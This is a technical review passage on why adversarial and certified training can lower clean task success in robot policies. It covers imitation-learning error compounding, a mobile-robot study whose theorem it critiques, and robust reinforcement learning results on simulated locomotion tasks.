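Guo and colleagues' half-point drop for π0 is much smaller than the roughly eight-point drop typical of CIFAR-10, although both use an image budget of 8/255. One possible reason is that, under the limited-data explanation, losses should occur mainly on new inputs. Standard LIBERO scores come from the training tasks, so they are closer to a classifier's training accuracy than to its test accuracy. If limited data is the main cause, the loss should be larger for objects and instructions that the policy has never seen.

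The separation argument changes when the output is an action. Suppose two camera images are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other and require actions $a$ and $a'$. An adversary can turn both into the same intermediate image, for which the policy can give only one action. That action will be wrong by at least $\|a-a'\|/2$ in at least one of the two cases. If $a$ and $a'$ differ by a few millimetres of arm movement, the task may well succeed anyway. An error is more likely to cause failure just before a gripper should close, because two nearly identical images can require opposite commands.

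## How prediction errors become failed robot tasks

How much clean success a robot loses depends on which errors adversarial training adds and whether the robot has a chance to correct them. A reaching task with one adjustable weight is simple enough to work out exactly.

### A reaching task with one weight

A robot hand observes its displacement $x$ from a target along a line and should move by $x$. Displacements follow a standard normal distribution in units of 10 cm. The policy outputs $wx$, so its action is always correct when $w=1$.

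An adversary shifts the observation by some $\mu$ with $|\mu|\le\varepsilon$. The policy then outputs $w(x+\mu)$, and its error is $(1-w)x-w\mu$. The adversary can always choose the sign of $\mu$ so that the two parts add up, which gives a worst-case squared loss of

$$\big(|1-w|\,|x|+\varepsilon|w|\big)^2 .$$

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in linear models with many inputs, the adversary adds $\varepsilon$ times a norm of the weights to every absolute error. If the budget $\varepsilon$ limits each input separately, that norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

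The average of $x^2$ is 1 and the average of $|x|$ is $m=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. For $w$ between 0 and 1, the expected worst-case loss is therefore

$$L(w)=(1-w)^2+2\varepsilon m\,w(1-w)+\varepsilon^2w^2 ,$$

and its slope at $w=1$ is $2\varepsilon(\varepsilon-m)$. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.80, the slope is negative, so lowering $w$ from 1 would raise the loss. Adversarial training then returns the perfect policy, at no clean cost. Each small reduction in $w$ weakens the attack in proportion to $\varepsilon$ but leaves the hand short in proportion to $|x|$, so it pays only when the budget exceeds the average displacement. Beyond that point the best weight is

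$$w=\frac{1-\varepsilon m}{1-2\varepsilon m+\varepsilon^2},$$

which reaches zero at $\varepsilon=1/m\approx1.25$.

| Budget ε | Trained weight w | Distance left after one clean move | Clean moves needed to cover 95% of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.80 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 25% | 3 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 50% | 5 |
| 1.2 | 0.08 | 92% | 36 |
| 1.25 and above | 0 | 100% | never |

With a target 20 cm away and no attack, the robot trained at $\varepsilon=1$ moves 10 cm, and the one trained at $\varepsilon=1.2$ moves 1.6 cm. Adding the clean loss to the training objective reduces this shortfall. If the clean and worst-case losses count equally, the threshold stays at 0.80, but the trained weight at $\varepsilon=1$ is 0.86 instead of 0.50.

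Ribeiro and colleagues find similar thresholds in larger linear models. When a model has more weights than training examples, adversarial training with a small enough budget finds the smallest weights that fit every example exactly. With a large enough budget, it sets all the weights to zero.

A camera policy has to infer the displacement from pixels, so pixel changes that people hardly notice can matter even when the threshold is 8 cm. Suppose one unit of displacement changes each useful pixel by $c$. To output $wx$, the weights on those pixels must sum to $w/c$, so a pixel budget of $\varepsilon_{\text{pix}}$ acts like a displacement budget of $\varepsilon_{\text{pix}}/c$. If $c$ is 8/255, the usual pixel budget of 8/255 acts like $\varepsilon=1$, and the trained robot stops halfway. Using more pixels of this kind doesn't help, because the adversary perturbs all of them at once.

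The range of budgets with no loss of clean performance also depends on perfectly consistent demonstrations. If the demonstrated movements vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the slope at $w=1$ is positive for every budget above zero, so $w$ starts to fall immediately. The early loss is small, with $w$ still at 0.95 when $\varepsilon=0.4$, half the threshold. Since human demonstrations always vary, a small loss of clean performance at small budgets is more realistic than none.

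### Which errors a second look corrects

The last column of the table assumes that the robot takes a new, unperturbed image after each move. Each move then multiplies the remaining distance by $1-w$, so a policy that covers only half the remaining distance per move ends up close to the target after five moves. The same policy fails if it closes the gripper after the first move. With $w=0.08$, the robot may run out of time even though every move is in the right direction.

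Other errors persist no matter how many times the policy observes the scene. If the policy adds a constant offset $b$ to every command, the hand settles at a distance $|b|/w$ from the target. Halving $w$ doubles this final error, so an adversarially trained policy with a smaller $w$ can be more sensitive to a small offset than a standard one.

Repeated observation also changes what the robot gains from robust training. Suppose the adversary shifts every image by the same $\mu$. Each move then changes the distance from $x$ to $(1-w)x-w\mu$, and the distance settles at $-\mu$ whatever the value of $w$. A smaller $w$ therefore only delays the damage from a persistent shift. It does help against a brief disturbance, because the hand moves only part of the way toward the wrong position before the next clean image arrives.

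### Errors that compound

Errors can also compound, because each action affects the policy's next input. A policy trained by plain imitation, or behaviour cloning, has learned only from states the demonstrator visited. One bad move can put the arm in a state unlike those in its training data, where the next prediction is less reliable.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Let $e$ be the probability of a wrong action in the demonstrator's states, $T$ the number of steps, and 1 the highest cost of any step. The first mistake occurs at step $t$ with probability at most $e$, and it can spoil all the remaining steps. Adding up these possibilities gives about $eT^2/2$, which is within their bound:

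$$J(\text{policy})\le J(\text{demonstrator})+T^2e ,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) accompanies the bound with an example by Kääriäinen in which the loss does grow this fast. A model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one, and during training it always receives the correct previous item. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would average 0.2 mistakes in 200 predictions if it kept receiving correct items. When it uses its own predictions instead, the formula for the example gives about 18 mistakes.

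The bound is smaller for a success rate, because a task can fail only once. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the bound as $R\,T\,e$, up to a constant, where $R$ is the largest total reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the success rate falls by at most about $Te$.

For example, if each step of a 200-step task has a small, independent chance $q$ of an error that ruins the attempt, the success rate is $(1-q)^{200}$. This is 96.1% at $q=0.02\%$ and 90.5% at $q=0.05\%$, so three more fatal errors in every 10,000 predictions lower clean success by nearly six points. A test on recorded demonstrations would need about 30,000 independent predictions per policy before the 95% interval for the difference in error rates excluded zero.

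The calculation also shows that most errors made by a working robot must be harmless or correctable. Adversarial training lowers the accuracy of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 by roughly eight points. If a robot policy made that many extra errors and each one ended the task, fewer than one attempt in ten million would succeed.

Foster and colleagues also show that a longer task does not always require more demonstrations. They analyse training with the logarithmic loss, which depends on the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrated action. For a deterministic demonstrator and a policy that uses the same weights at every step, their bound on lost reward depends on $R$ and the number of demonstrations but not on $T$. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the lost reward did not grow with the length of the task. The bound holds only if the policy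 can represent the demonstrator's behaviour and training fits the clean demonstrations. It does not cover adversarial training, which can select $w=0.5$ even when $w=1$ is available.

### When deviations fade

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also give a condition that limits the harm from mistakes. If a demonstrator who takes over after any single wrong action would lose at most $u$ compared with a correct action, the policy's extra loss is at most $uTe$. When the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra loss grows only in proportion to $T$.

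In this version, however, $e$ is the error rate in the states that the learned policy itself reaches. The DAgger algorithm keeps that rate low by running the policy, asking the demonstrator for the correct action in each state it visits, and retraining on all the data.

Adversarial training of a camera policy provides no such corrections, because the target is always the demonstrated action. An arm that has drifted 2 cm off course produces a different image and needs a different action. If that image is similar to the on-course image, adversarial training may even teach the policy to ignore the drift, just as the reaching policy learns to respond too weakly to $x$.

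The probability of a wrong action, $e$, is also a poor measure for robots because their commands are usually continuous. A learned policy almost never reproduces a continuous command exactly, so $e$ would be close to 1, and the size of the error matters instead. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the ratio of the error during execution to the error on the demonstrations can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the physical system is stable and the demonstrator's behaviour is smooth and deterministic.

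The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. A policy that imitates the demonstrator closely enough on one system destabilizes the other. The result holds for smooth policies that choose one action at a time, whether they are deterministic or add the same random noise in every state. It describes a worst case, which sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid.

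The condition under which action errors fade is called incremental stability. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, define it by two constants, $C\ge1$ and $\rho<1$, such that the effect of an action error shrinks by a factor of $\rho$ with every step. If two runs start in the same state and their actions never differ by more than $\delta$, then their states never differ by more than

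$$C\delta\,(1+\rho+\rho^2+\dots)=\frac{C\delta}{1-\rho}.$$

With $C=1$ and $\rho=0.9$, an error of 1 mm in every command moves the arm at most 1 cm off course, however long the task is. Robot arms often come close to meeting the condition because the policy only sets a desired position, and a fast low-level controller steers the arm towards it.

Even when the arm is stable, errors can grow if the policy overreacts. In the reaching example, each move by a policy with $w=2.1$ overshoots the target and ends 10% farther from it than it started, so after 50 moves the error has grown more than a hundredfold. Adversarial training would lower such a weight, so in this case it could improve clean performance.

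Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues show that action chunking, in which the robot carries out several predicted actions before using a new observation, keeps errors from growing exponentially when the arm is stable by itself. For less stable systems, they recommend adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions while recording, so the data include corrections.

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, found a large benefit from chunking on two simulated tasks with an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations. Policies that chose one action at a time almost always failed, while policies that executed 25 actions at a time did well. Compounding errors were only part of the reason, since a policy that chose every action separately, but from an observation up to nine steps old, also performed well. The gap between single actions and chunks narrowed when the simulated demonstrator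 replanned at every step, which suggests that single-action policies also fail because they cannot follow a demonstrator's longer plans.

Long action chunks give the policy fewer opportunities to correct a weak response. A 200-step task with 25-step chunks allows eight observations. If each chunk covers the fraction $w$ of the remaining distance, eight chunks leave less than 1% of the initial distance at $w=0.5$ but about half of it at $w=0.08$.

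### Why average prediction error is a poor guide

Some prediction errors matter more than others, so researchers can't reliably estimate the clean-success drop from recorded demonstrations alone. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) compared prediction error with task success over 930 attempts by a low-cost arm to put a ball in a basket. The policy with the lowest action error on held-out demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts, the arm never left its starting position.

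That policy had learned from recordings that began with an idle moment before the demonstrator moved. After Cowling removed the idle moments, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70. The problem could not show up in the held-out data because the demonstrator always started moving eventually.

Cowling measured action error over different numbers of future steps for different policies, which distorts some of the comparisons, but measured both SmolVLA and π0.5 over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but they succeeded in 38% and 73% of attempts. Counting only attempts in which the arm moved, their success rates were 71% and 73%. Guo and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between loss and success within a single model, so it may not hold between policies with different training.

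The timing of errors matters too. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured action error only during critical moments, such as grasping, inserting or aligning an object. It also adjusted for small differences in timing and for the way the robot combines successive predictions. Across 27 policies in simulation, the rank correlation between error and success was −0.87 with this measure and −0.61 with ordinary squared error. When the policies differed only in the amount of training data, those with higher ordinary error tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of +0.90. An adversarially trained policy could therefore have a low average error and still lose clean success if its extra errors occur during grasping.

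Two policies can have nearly the same error at each moment on recorded data and different errors on the robot. Park and Levine trained policies on the same information but scaled the inputs differently. Training and validation errors were almost indistinguishable, but success differed substantially. Errors in the states that the policies reached on their own corresponded better to success.

### Trials on a mobile robot

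In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) measured the loss on a real four-wheeled robot that follows a person from about one metre away. The person switches the robot on and off with gestures, which one network recognizes in camera images. Another network converts readings from a LiDAR, a laser distance sensor, into one of seven driving commands.

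The vision network was a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers trained its last few layers on 1,825 images in three classes (switch on, switch off and idle), using a single-step attack that could change each pixel by at most 0, 1 or 2 out of 255. They then ran the robot in seven scenarios, including direct sunlight and an operator in a surgical mask, and counted how often a misread gesture changed the robot's mode.

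The LiDAR network was trained on 2,705 samples, either with standard training (level 0) or to obey a safety rule at one of three levels of strictness. At level 1, the robot must not drive forward if three neighbouring laser beams measure less than 20 cm, whatever the other beams measure up to 3 m. At level 2, one beam under 20 cm is enough. Level 3 extends the range of the other beams to 4 m.

| Network | Training | Training accuracy | Clean validation accuracy | Result in seven scenarios |
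|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Standard, ε = 0 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 wrong mode changes |
| Vision | Adversarial, ε = 1/255 | 52.0% under attack | 92.8% | 2 wrong mode changes |
| Vision | Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 32.5% under attack | 71.9% | 18 wrong mode changes |
| LiDAR | Standard, level 0 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 completed |
| LiDAR | Certified, level 1 | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 completed |
| LiDAR | Certified, level 2 | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 completed |
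| LiDAR | Certified, level 3 | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 completed |

The rise from 2 to 18 wrong mode changes is unlikely to be chance. If the errors were independent, two equally reliable networks would produce a split at least this uneven in about one of every 2,500 comparisons. The errors also occurred in all seven scenarios, so no single difficult scene explains them. But the equal counts at budgets of 0 and 1 are too small to show that the weaker adversarial training was harmless, especially since clean accuracy fell by 5.6 points.

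The vision network trained at a budget of 2 became worse without becoming robust. Its accuracy under attack was 32.5% even on training images, about the same as guessing among three equally common classes. This may be because training changed only the last few layers, leaving earlier layers with features that an attacker could easily change. The mid-sized CIFAR-10 network described earlier kept 89.0% clean accuracy at the same pixel budget, so the 26.5-point loss on the robot is weak evidence about the effect of adversarially training a whole network.

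The effect of a misread gesture lasts because the robot stays in the wrong mode until another gesture changes it. In written comments for TechTalks' *Adversarial training reduces safety of neural networks in robots*, Lechner said that the robot sporadically turned itself on and off, and that in robotics it matters where errors occur. The article gives the example of two networks with the same error rate. One makes scattered errors that do little harm, while the other makes several in a row and crashes the robot. Switching modes only after several frames give the same prediction would prevent many isolated errors from having any effect, but not a run of them.

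The LiDAR results come from certified training rather than adversarial training. Adversarial training searches for a bad input and may miss the worst one, so it minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training usually minimizes an upper bound, as *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) explains. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible output. These ranges become wider than necessary as the calculation proceeds through the network. The safety regions were also far larger than the neighbourhood of a recorded sample, so adversarial training with small perturbations may not cause a comparable drop in performance.

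At level 1, the network still fit its training data with high accuracy, but its validation accuracy fell by 7.9 points, more than the margin of error of about ±4.6 points for two sets of 570 samples. Raghunathan and colleagues studied robust classifiers that generalized less well in the same way. At level 3, the network could no longer fit even the training data.

The robot failed in more scenarios as the safety rule became stricter. The level 1 network failed to drive around boxes and through a narrow hallway, the level 2 network also failed at a gate, and the level 3 network failed everywhere. Each scenario has only one result, so only the level 3 network's failure in all seven is clearly more than chance. At levels 1 and 2, the robot failed only while driving forward, near the limits of the safety rule. Some of the robot's caution comes from the rule itself, since at level 2 it forbids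 driving forward if even one of about 240 beams gives a short reading.

The standard LiDAR network completed every scenario, but an attack could make it drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead. The certified networks could not be made to do this. The scenarios included no attacks, so they measured the task success lost through safety training but not the protection it gave against attacks.

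### What the accompanying theorem proves

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues describe the errors of a robot network in three ways, using a loss threshold $\eta$.

- A transient error is an isolated input with a loss above $\eta$, while all other inputs within a small distance have losses below it.
- A systematic error is a loss above $\eta$ on every input.
- A conditional error is a region of inputs where the average loss is above $\eta$, while the average elsewhere is below it.

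By these definitions, the reaching policy with $w=0.5$ has a conditional error. Its clean loss is $0.25x^2$, which is large for distant targets and approaches zero as the target gets closer. Because the definitions concern nearby inputs rather than moments in time, a robot that stands still may encounter the same transient error repeatedly.

The researchers classify the vision network's errors as transient and the LiDAR network's errors as conditional. To explain them, they generalize adversarial training to safety domains, which are regions $D_i$ of inputs with a required output. Training minimizes the average clean loss plus $\lambda$ times the average worst-case loss over the domains. Their Theorem 1 states that

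$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}\mid x\in\textstyle\bigcup_i D_i]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}\mid x\notin\textstyle\bigcup_i D_i].$$

The theorem compares the same trained network's loss inside and outside the safety domains. It doesn't compare a robust network with a standard one, so it can't establish that robust training lowers clean task success. The inequality could hold even if robust training had reduced the loss everywhere. For ordinary adversarial training, the domains are tiny neighbourhoods of the training images, and almost every new image lies outside them. The theorem then amounts to the familiar observation that networks do better on their training data than on new data.

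The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the loss inside the domains is at most $\delta$ and that the total training loss is at least $\delta$, but a later step requires the clean part alone to be at least $\delta$. Suppose that $\delta=0.10$ and $\lambda=1$, the loss is 0.10 throughout the domains, and the clean loss is 0.02 both in training and outside the domains. The total training loss is then 0.12, which satisfies the assumptions, yet the loss is higher inside the domains than outside. The theorem needs the stronger assumption that the clean training loss is at least $\delta$.

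Implication 1 is meant to show that the errors added by safety training lie near the boundaries of the domains. It assumes that training samples more than a distance $K$ apart do not affect each other's loss. An error caused by a safety domain must then lie within $K$ of some point in that domain. The published formula reverses the inequality and places the error at least $K$ from every point in every domain, which contradicts the heading. The argument for the formula contains the same mistake, because it applies the assumption to points closer than $K$.

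The formula agrees with the heading, and with the LiDAR network's failures near the limits of its safety rule, if the inequality is reversed and only one nearby domain point is required. The formula still assumes locality, which is doubtful for a neural network because all inputs share the same weights. Lechner told TechTalks that the theory is limited and suggests that adversarial training changes how much weight different parts of the data receive.

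## Locomotion and control policies trained by reinforcement against an adversary

Unlike Lechner and colleagues' robot, which learned from fixed recordings, a policy trained by reinforcement can practise against the adversary while the robot is moving, and so learn to recover. Most experiments use four simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics engine. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, and Ant has four.

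These experiments report return, the total reward over an episode, instead of a success rate. Clean return is the return with nothing perturbed. In the usual versions of the tasks, the reward is mainly for forward speed, and every robot except HalfCheetah also earns a bonus for each step until it falls. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a HalfCheetah return of 7,000 means an average speed of roughly 7 metres per second. A lower return can mean a slower gait or more falls, and papers rarely report the two separately.

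### Observations, actions and forces

An observation adversary falsifies the sensor readings the policy receives but does not move the robot's body. An action adversary alters the command after the policy has chosen it. A force or dynamics adversary pushes the body or changes properties such as its mass and friction.

Defending against these adversaries can require opposite changes to a policy, as the one-weight reaching task shows. A smaller weight makes the policy respond more weakly, which delays the damage from a constant shift in the observations but increases the final error when the adversary adds a constant offset to every command.

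The policy also has a better chance against an action adversary because its observations are still accurate. A well-trained policy tends to correct each disturbance at the next step (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020, *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*).

### Observation attacks and smooth policies

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalized the first case as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is $s$, the adversary shows the policy an observation $\nu(s)$ from an allowed set $B(s)$. The policy chooses its action from $\nu(s)$, but the simulator computes the reward and next state from $s$.

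An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is best in every state, but there may be no such policy when an adversary can change how states appear. In a three-state example, the adversary swaps the appearance of states that need different actions. The policy that is optimal without the adversary then earns no reward, while a policy that acts at random still earns some.

They also bound how much return an attack can take away. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the clean return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$, discounted by $\gamma$ per step, and $\tilde V_\pi(s)$ its return under the worst adversary. Then

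$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big]\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\tfrac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward of any step and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical action distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

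The bound is very loose. With the common choice $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 $R_{\max}$, although no two returns can differ by more than 200 $R_{\max}$. It is therefore informative only when perturbations change the action distribution by less than about 1%. It also does not protect clean return, because it compares a policy with itself under attack. A robot that ignores its sensors and stands still satisfies it perfectly.

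Its practical use is to motivate a penalty on policies that react sharply to small changes. For a policy that draws actions from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big).$$

Like the robust term in TRADES, the regularizer compares the network's output on a perturbed input with its output on the clean input. A weight $\kappa$ sets the regularizer's strength. SA-PPO adds this regularizer to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

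Simply training on attacked observations did much worse. With half the training steps under attack, clean return fell from 3,168 to 174 on Hopper and from 4,620 to −11 on Walker2d. But those attacks searched for observations with a low estimated value, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues themselves describe as the wrong target for an observation attack. In a follow-up paper, the same group's version of critic-based adversarial training had clean returns of 2,755 on Hopper and 4,058 on Walker2d, so the collapse was probably due more to the earlier set-up than to adversarial training in general.

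### Learning the adversary, or estimating its damage

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains both the policy and the adversary by reinforcement learning. While the policy is fixed, training the adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which its actions are perturbations to the robot's observations and its reward is the negative of the robot's reward. The learned adversary made a standard Ant policy walk backwards, for a return of −872, whereas earlier attacks made it stop.

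Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) updates the policy against the current adversary, then the adversary against the new policy, and repeats. False readings hide the true state, which makes past observations useful. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore also tried a policy with memory, using a recurrent network called an LSTM. Their strongest version combines ATLA, the LSTM and the smoothness penalty.

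WocaR-RL, from Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, does without a trained adversary. It trains a second value network to estimate the return under the worst attack:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\min_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Big].$$

The set $\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')$ contains every action that some allowed perturbation could cause the policy to take. The policy is then trained to maximize its ordinary objective plus $\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}$ times this worst-case value, with a smoothness penalty that is stronger in states where a wrong action does more harm. Since the exact set is hard to compute, the method uses a larger set that contains it, so the estimate is more pessimistic than the true worst case.

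### Clean and attacked returns

Liang and colleagues ran the same attacks on six kinds of agent. Each cell below gives clean return, then the lowest average return under any attack. PA-ATLA is ATLA with a stronger learned attacker, and RADIAL trains on a loss built from guaranteed bounds on the network's output. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much an attack can change each normalized sensor reading.

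| Agent | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Ant, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 3,167 / 160 | 4,472 / 804 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 856 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 4,292 / −1,296 |
| ATLA with smoothness penalty | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 5,359 / 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 5,469 / 2,986 |
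| RADIAL | 3,740 / 1,439 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 4,724 / 2,674 | 5,076 / 1,544 |
| WocaR | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,032 / 4,269 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

All five robust agents have a higher clean return than the standard agent on Hopper and a lower one on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Walker2d, the change ranges from −14% to +17%. SA-PPO has the largest loss, 49% on HalfCheetah, which means the robot runs at about half the speed. WocaR loses 15% on HalfCheetah and only 2% on Ant, where the loss is well within the variation between episodes.

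Each cell reports averages over 50 episodes for a single trained agent, chosen from 30 for its middling performance. The clean returns of the standard, SA-PPO and ATLA agents are identical to those in the 2021 ATLA paper, which picked the agent of median robustness from 21, so the agreement between the two papers is not an independent replication. An agent of median robustness also may not have a typical clean return.

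The agent in the standard row also uses a plain feedforward network, while the ATLA and WocaR agents use LSTMs. The 2021 paper includes the matching controls, and using them changes the comparison.

| Task | Feedforward, standard → ATLA | Change | LSTM, standard → ATLA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 → 2,559 | −19% | 3,060 → 3,487 | +14% |
| Walker2d | 4,472 → 3,138 | −30% | 2,785 → 3,920 | +41% |
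| HalfCheetah | 7,117 → 5,417 | −24% | 5,609 → 5,766 | +3% |
| Ant | 5,687 → 4,894 | −14% | 5,696 → 5,612 | −1% |

Training against the adversary lowered clean return on every task when the policy was a feedforward network, but with an LSTM it raised clean return on three tasks and hardly changed it on Ant. On HalfCheetah, switching to the LSTM lowered return by 1,508 points even without adversarial training, so comparing the LSTM ATLA agent with standard feedforward PPO wrongly attributes a loss from the architecture to robust training. The gains with the LSTM may arise because memory helps the policy handle false readings. The standard LSTM agents may also have been poorly trained, since the one on Walker2d scored far below its feedforward counterpart.

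### Adversaries that push the robot or override its commands

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced RARL, which trains a policy against an adversary that applies physical forces to the robot. The adversary can push Hopper's foot, both of Walker2d's feet, or HalfCheetah's feet and torso. The policy and the adversary train in turns, as in ATLA. The maximum force sets how severe the training is, and at zero force the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

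Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with standard training. The best RARL policy had a higher clean return than the best standard one on HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418), and a slightly lower one on Hopper (3,590 against 3,614) and a swimming task (354 against 358). The paper reports returns under disturbance only as graphs, which show RARL ahead against a newly trained adversary and for most changes in mass and friction.

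RARL's mean clean return over all 50 policies was higher on all four tasks, including the two where its best policy was slightly worse. On those two, adversarial training seems to have improved poor runs without improving good ones. The spread between runs also shrank considerably on Hopper.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the policy's actions in one of two ways. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action $\bar a$ replaces the policy's action $a$ with probability $\alpha$ at each step, like a sudden shove. In the noisy version, the robot executes a blend of the two, $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$, at every step, which is more like a steady force or an unexpectedly heavy body. They set $\alpha=0.1$, so the probabilistic adversary controls about one step in ten.

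Both versions beat standard training on most tasks even without perturbations, based on five training runs per configuration and 100 test episodes for each. The main exception was InvertedPendulum, where the robot balances a pole on a cart and the probabilistic version did worse than standard training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too strong for the policy to learn to balance at all. They had also tuned the settings on Hopper and reused them for the other tasks.

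### Why clean return can rise

Part of the gain probably comes from fewer falls. The standard Hopper agent's return had a standard deviation of 542 across episodes, compared with 2 for SA-PPO. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the standard agent apparently fell early in some episodes and the robust one in almost none. Humanoid, a two-legged body with 376 state variables, shows the same pattern. In the 2020 experiments, its clean return rose from 5,271 to 6,624 with the smoothness penalty, and the standard deviation dropped from 1,074 to 26. HalfCheetah episodes don't end when the robot falls, and every robust agent in the table was slower on that task.

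A smoother policy also reacts less to meaningless differences between similar states, which is a form of regularization. The adversary pushes the robot into states it would not otherwise visit, so the policy explores more widely. Tessler and colleagues separated these two effects by keeping the robust objective but collecting training data without the adversary's interference. The noisy version kept most of its improvement, which suggests that regularization caused it. The probabilistic version needed both the robust objective and the interference. It outperformed standard training even when they removed the random exploration noise that this kind of learning normally relies on.

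Some of the gains come from chance or unequal training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues approximated the maximization in the smoothness penalty in two ways. One gave a clean Walker2d return of 4,912 and the other 4,487, against 4,620 for standard PPO, so the same penalty appeared to help or hurt depending on the solver. RADIAL's 17% gain on Walker2d came with more training steps than standard PPO had. With equal steps, RADIAL scored 2,143, less than half the standard return.

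Weak baselines inflate the gains further. The 2020 paper also added the smoothness penalty to DDPG, an older algorithm, and Walker2d's clean return rose from 1,870 to as much as 4,540, still below ordinary PPO's. On Hopper, where standard DDPG already scored 3,302, the penalty lowered the average slightly.

### Why worst-case training produces cautious robots

Under a worst-case objective, a behaviour's score depends partly on its return under attack, even if no attack ever comes. Suppose a fast gait earns a return of 10 without an attack and 0 under the worst one, while a slow, crouched gait earns 7 and 6. If training maximizes clean return plus $\kappa$ times worst-case return, the fast gait scores 10 and the slow one $7+6\kappa$. The robot therefore runs fast and keeps its full clean return when $\kappa$ is below 0.5, but above that it crouches and loses 3 points in every undisturbed episode.

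Liang and colleagues trained agents on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah with 40 values of $\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}$ and found that clean return fell as worst-case return rose. Their robust Walker2d agent lowers its body as it walks, while the PA-ATLA agent hops on one leg. Liang and colleagues suspect that the hopping is a defence fitted to one particular attacker.

The smoothness penalty makes policies cautious in a different way, because a policy whose output barely changes with its input cannot react quickly. On Hopper, the strongest penalty tested in the 2021 paper, $\kappa=1$, reduced clean return to 1,436, compared with 3,705 for the SA-PPO agent in the paper's main results. SA-PPO on Ant may also have been over-regularized. It scored 4,986 with random noise added to its observations and only 4,292 without, so its behaviour without noise was clearly not the best it could do.

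How cautious the robot becomes also depends on whether the adversary is limited to realistic disturbances. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make training unstable and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the robot from doing the task. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) notes that most earlier methods assume someone has already tuned the range of disturbances to suit deployment. If that range includes conditions the robot will never meet, the policy gives up speed to withstand them.

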